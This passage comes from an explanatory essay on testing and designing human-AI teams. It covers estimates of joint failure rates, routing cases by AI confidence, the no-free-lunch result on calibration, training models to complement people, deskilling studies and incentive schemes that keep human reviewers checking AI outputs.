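| 500 hard and 500 other | 1.8 points | 0.16 points |

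The overall estimate of joint failure is 5% of the hard-case rate plus 95% of the rate on other cases, or 1.1%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be about 10%. The stratified sample also halves the error in the overall rate, because most joint failures occur on hard cases. A split of 400 hard cases and 600 others would minimize that error, but the improvement would be small.

The standard error understates the uncertainty from ordinary cases. If 0.1% of ordinary cases end in joint failure, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no joint failures. The upper bound on their joint failure rate would then be 0.6%, and since ordinary cases make up 95% of the mix, they could add almost 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. A hospital that needs to rule this out has to test more ordinary cases too.

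Adding readers to a study does not make up for having too few cases. If 20 radiologists each read the same 50 hard scans, they produce 1,000 readings, but the AI system has still attempted only 50 scans. If it fails on 30% of such scans, the standard error of its estimated failure rate is 6.5 percentage points, regardless of the number of radiologists. Additional readers do make the estimate of human difficulty more precise and show how much people differ.

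Weighting also can't correct for how an unusual mix of cases changes people's behaviour. In Kosovicheva and colleagues' experiment with road-hazard clips, people missed far more hazards when hazards were rare. Participants who see a hard case every other time may stay more alert than they would at work, and those who see many wrong outputs may trust the tool less. Mixing a few test cases into ordinary work over several months keeps people's attention and trust closer to normal, but collecting 500 hard-case readings then takes much longer. In medicine, the test cases must not delay anyone's care.

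### Cases that no test can cover

Testers can estimate how often new kinds of cases will turn up, but not how well people and AI will handle them. Suppose 1,000 consecutive patients include 12 whose diagnosis appears only once in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate then puts the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis not yet in the sample at about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. Such patients could add anywhere from 0 to 1.2 points to the joint failure rate, depending on how often the person and the AI system fail on them. The upper figure is more than the whole 1.1% in the example above. The estimate assumes that future patients resemble past ones, which stops being true when a new disease appears.

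For some cases, nobody ever learns the right answer. A patient may recover before anyone identifies the illness, or a suspicious spot may never develop further. Leaving these cases out probably makes the results look too good, because a case that no later investigation resolves was probably hard to begin with. Having a panel of experts supply the answer helps only if they know something the person and the AI system did not. If the experts make the same mistake as the person and the AI system, the test counts it as a success.

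Testers can at least show how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose they have 500 hard cases, lack the right answer for 20, and count 96 joint failures among the other 480. The joint failure rate is 20% if they leave out the 20 cases. Across all 500, it would be 19.2% if none of the 20 were joint failures and 23.2% if all of them were.

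## Ways to make the two fail on different cases

### Sending each case to the better judge

One way to use the differences between a person and an AI system is *routing*, which means deciding case by case whose answer to follow. Routing can prevent a mistake when only one of them is wrong, but not when both are. It requires a signal, available before anyone knows the right answer, that indicates when the AI system is wrong and the person is right. The usual candidate is the AI system's confidence.

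*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this on 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. More than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them, and the model also rated its confidence. The researchers left out 300 questions that were too easy for the model, tuned their routing rules on 40% of the rest and tested the rules on the other 952.

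The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain far too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. The rules achieved almost none of that possible gain because the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. On the questions about deception, confidence was no better than chance for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

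On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right only 37.7% of the time. But people working alone were right on just 28.4% of them, so the model's low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for both. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone. They gained 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers that the model could have given without them. Sending each question to whichever would get it right, the model or an unaided person, would have scored 53.3%. People therefore knew some things the model didn't, but the researchers had no way to tell when.

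Confidence was more useful in a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their AI estimates were *calibrated*, which means that about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true really were true. If x is the AI's estimate and V(x) is the accuracy of people who see it, the AI should decide alone whenever:

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

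If the AI's estimate is 90%, following it is right nine times in ten, so a person should decide only if they would be right more often. The best policy in the experiment automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

Systems with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

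### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that calibration alone can't make routing safe. A fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer might average them or follow whichever is further from 50%. Any such rule does worse than the less accurate party on some set of cases, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

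The method of their proof gives a small example. A person and an AI system each estimate the chance of disease in 32 patients, six of whom are ill:

| Patients | Ill? | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Right alone | More confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 20% | Person | Wrong |
| 3 | Yes | 20% | 75% | AI | Wrong |
| 1 | No | 75% | 0% | AI | Right |
| 1 | No | 0% | 75% | Person | Right |
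| 12 | No | 0% | 20% | Both | Right |
| 12 | No | 20% | 0% | Both | Right |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, of the four patients the person gives a 75% chance of being ill, three are ill, and of the fifteen given 20%, three are ill. Each party judges 28 of the 32 patients correctly. Following the more confident party gets only 26 right, because 20% is further from 50% than 75% is, so the rule picks the wrong party for every ill patient. Averaging the two estimates also gets 26 right.

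Records of both estimates and the outcomes for past patients would solve the problem. They would show that patients with one estimate of 75% and one of 20% are always ill, and a rule based on this would get all 32 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either independent predictions or data of this kind. A test produces such data if it collects separate answers from the person and the AI system.

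The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain. The other can then safely defer to it, as some tennis tournaments do with automated line calls. Being 95% confident isn't enough, because the other party's answer may be a sign that this case is one of the 5% it gets wrong.

The theorem implies that every such rule fails somewhere, but the failures may be rare, so a simple rule could work well in a particular hospital. The hospital would need records to know whether it does, and records of hard cases accumulate slowly. A rule learned mostly from ordinary cases could send the hard ones to the wrong party.

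### Training an AI system on what people miss

Routing works with the mistakes that people and the AI system already make. A developer could instead change the AI system's mistakes by giving more weight in training to cases that people get wrong, even if this lowers its average accuracy.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the person was wrong on 5% of the 800 easy cases and 30% of the 200 difficult ones. Program A was wrong on 40 easy and 60 difficult cases, so the expected number of joint failures was 20. Suppose retraining cuts the program's mistakes on difficult cases to 20 but raises its mistakes on easy cases to 120. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but the expected joint failures fall from 20 to 12. The retraining is worthwhile only if people reject most of the additional wrong outputs on easy cases.

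Another option is to train the AI system on information that the person doesn't already have. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that such a system may help a team more than a slightly stronger one without that information. This would make it harder for the person to count the same evidence twice.

Prompting an existing model to think differently would be much cheaper than retraining it. Byun and Wilder (2026) tried this with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. Without special prompts, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 for forecasts of future events and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of the correlation in forecasting errors is probably unavoidable, since everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it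 happens.

The prompts included instructions to correct likely human errors, to argue against the obvious view and to rely on different information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Asking the model to correct human errors even raised the correlation for future events to 0.995.

Only asking for contrarian predictions about the social science experiments succeeded, moving the correlation to −0.34. The model's squared error rose by 23%, but the error of the combined human and model predictions fell by 4%. This is a small gain on one task, but it shows that a less accurate model can be more useful when its predictions are combined with people's.

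Byun and Wilder also worked out why the sign of the correlation matters to someone who doesn't know how good the AI is at a new task. If the errors are negatively correlated, a person who is sure only that the AI's predictions have some minimum link with the truth can still improve by giving them a little weight. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of improving only if:

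γ < δ × s

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is error. Because s is small for an expert, even a slight overlap in errors can remove the guarantee. An expert who knew exactly how the errors overlapped could still benefit from any new information in the AI's predictions.

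Byun and Wilder call for models trained to complement people, but they did not train one. Developers who try will need many cases that people got wrong, with independently confirmed answers. Even then, training won't help where the evidence is missing.

### Keeping people's unaided skill

The overlap can also grow if people lose the ability to catch mistakes they once would have caught. The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. Several doctors proposed versions of this in letters about the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. One letter recommends periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Another, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, adds training in recognising serrated polyps and early cancers, the proposal aimed most directly at hard cases. Neither letter reports a test of these ideas.

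Days without AI may not provide much practice on hard cases. If 5% of patients have a serrated lesion and a doctor examines ten patients without AI one day a month, the doctor will see only about six such patients a year. Patients examined on those days also lose any benefit from the program. A simulator can present hard cases far more often and without risk, but they have to resemble real ones. The Flight 447 copilots had practiced for stalls, but their practice did not resemble a real stall.

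The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has so far taken a more modest position, published in December 2025 as *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. The society says doctors need basic competence in endoscopy before using AI, should know about automation bias and should not rely on AI alone. Clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce a system. They may need a period without AI to see its effect on doctors' own ability, and could withdraw the system if it does harm.

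The curriculum does not require regular work without AI, and makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or first learn without it. Its six statements rest on expert opinion because the authors found no prospective studies to grade. The suggested monitoring could also miss a fall in the detection of serrated lesions, since the adenoma detection rate doesn't normally include them.

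How much unaided work would be enough is unclear. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, offers a formula for the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

share = γ / (φπ + γ)

In this formula, γ is how fast skill fades, φ is how fast people learn from the AI's failures, and π is how often it fails. Bauer's estimates give a share of 75% in software, where the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% in radiology, where it fails 10% of the time. If the radiology AI failed only 1% of the time, the share would be about 99%, which would leave almost no use for the AI.

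This result depends on Bauer's assumption that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer can also learn from cases the AI gets right, so the true share could be much lower. Bauer chose the numbers to fit published evidence rather than measuring them in a workplace.

People may also keep more skill if they ask AI for less. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to encourage this in an experiment with 704 British adults. Participants practised ten fraction problems, and most groups had an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some participants saw a message after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a right answer if they had asked for no more than general guidance, but only 1 point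 if they had asked for the answer. Everyone then took a six-question test without the assistant.

| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the answer | Right on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for an answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a right answer on the test by about 50% (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Both results are borderline and count as significant because the researchers had planned one-sided tests. The points had no significant effect on either outcome, though they made people use the assistant less overall.

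People who got feedback did about as well as those who never had AI, so at best the feedback prevented a loss. There may have been little loss to prevent, since access to AI alone did not significantly lower test scores. The experiment lasted one session and measured how well people practised a school skill, not how well experts keep their skills over months. Maier and colleagues also don't report separate results for the harder problems. So none of this evidence shows that practice without AI, or feedback on its use, reduces failures on hard cases.

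### Removing the supervisor in name only

A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct outputs in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents and raises the chance of catching a mistake from zero to 80%. If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, checking corrects the result in 8% of cases. A reviewer paid a fixed sum for each correct result would need at least $6.25 per result to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, that minimum rises to $62.50.

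Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's mistakes become rarer. Bastani and Cachon had earlier reached a similar conclusion, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises. A company might therefore rationally choose a less reliable AI system that keeps people engaged, or drop the reviewer and accept occasional failures. Dell'Acqua argues from a formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better algorithm can produce worse combined results because people make less effort.

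The effect may be smaller in practice. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, but this had little effect on the quality of their own information. Many professionals also care about their work for reasons other than a bonus.

Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong AI outputs in a small share of cases and paying a bonus for each one that a reviewer corrects. If 5% of cases contain a planted mistake, a bonus of $12.50 is enough to make the 50-cent check worthwhile. The bonuses cost the company an average of 50 cents per case, however accurate the AI is.

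But the model assumes that a reviewer who tries hard enough will catch every mistake. That assumption fails in the cases where the reviewer would have been wrong alone, because a bonus can't help someone find a tumour they are unable to see. If the planted mistakes are easy to spot, reviewers may also learn to look only for those. In medicine, someone would have to make sure that no planted mistake affected a patient's treatment.

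The alternative is to drop nominal human review of the cases the AI handles reliably, automate them, and give people more time for the rest. In the invented mix of 10,000 cases used to compare measures of joint failure, the AI got 190 of the 9,500 ordinary cases wrong and people got 285 wrong, so automating those cases would produce fewer mistakes than people working alone. A perfectly attentive reviewer could do much better, because people were right on 180 of the 190 cases the AI got wrong, but a reviewer who approves everything would catch none of those mistakes.

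The Swedish mammography trial partly followed this approach, since its program saved work by sending some scans to one radiologist instead of two. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that fully automating the easy ones would be safe.

The main objection is that people would see fewer cases, all of them hard. They would lose the routine practice that keeps them familiar with normal cases, like Bainbridge's operators, who take over only when something has gone wrong. But they would get more practice on the cases where they are needed, and might stay more alert because mistakes would no longer be rare. No experiment described here compares these effects over months of work.

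Better AI also leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still give people some statements to check, but far fewer than with the older GPT-4o, and would be barely more accurate than full automation. That estimate is for lay fact-checkers, and specialists might add more.

A company that automates its ordinary cases could have people work through a random sample of them without seeing the AI's answers. This would preserve some routine practice, reveal mistakes the AI made with high confidence, and provide the paired records needed for routing. But in the mix of cases above, a sample of 500 ordinary cases would contain only about ten of the AI's mistakes, and might well miss a rare kind of mistake.
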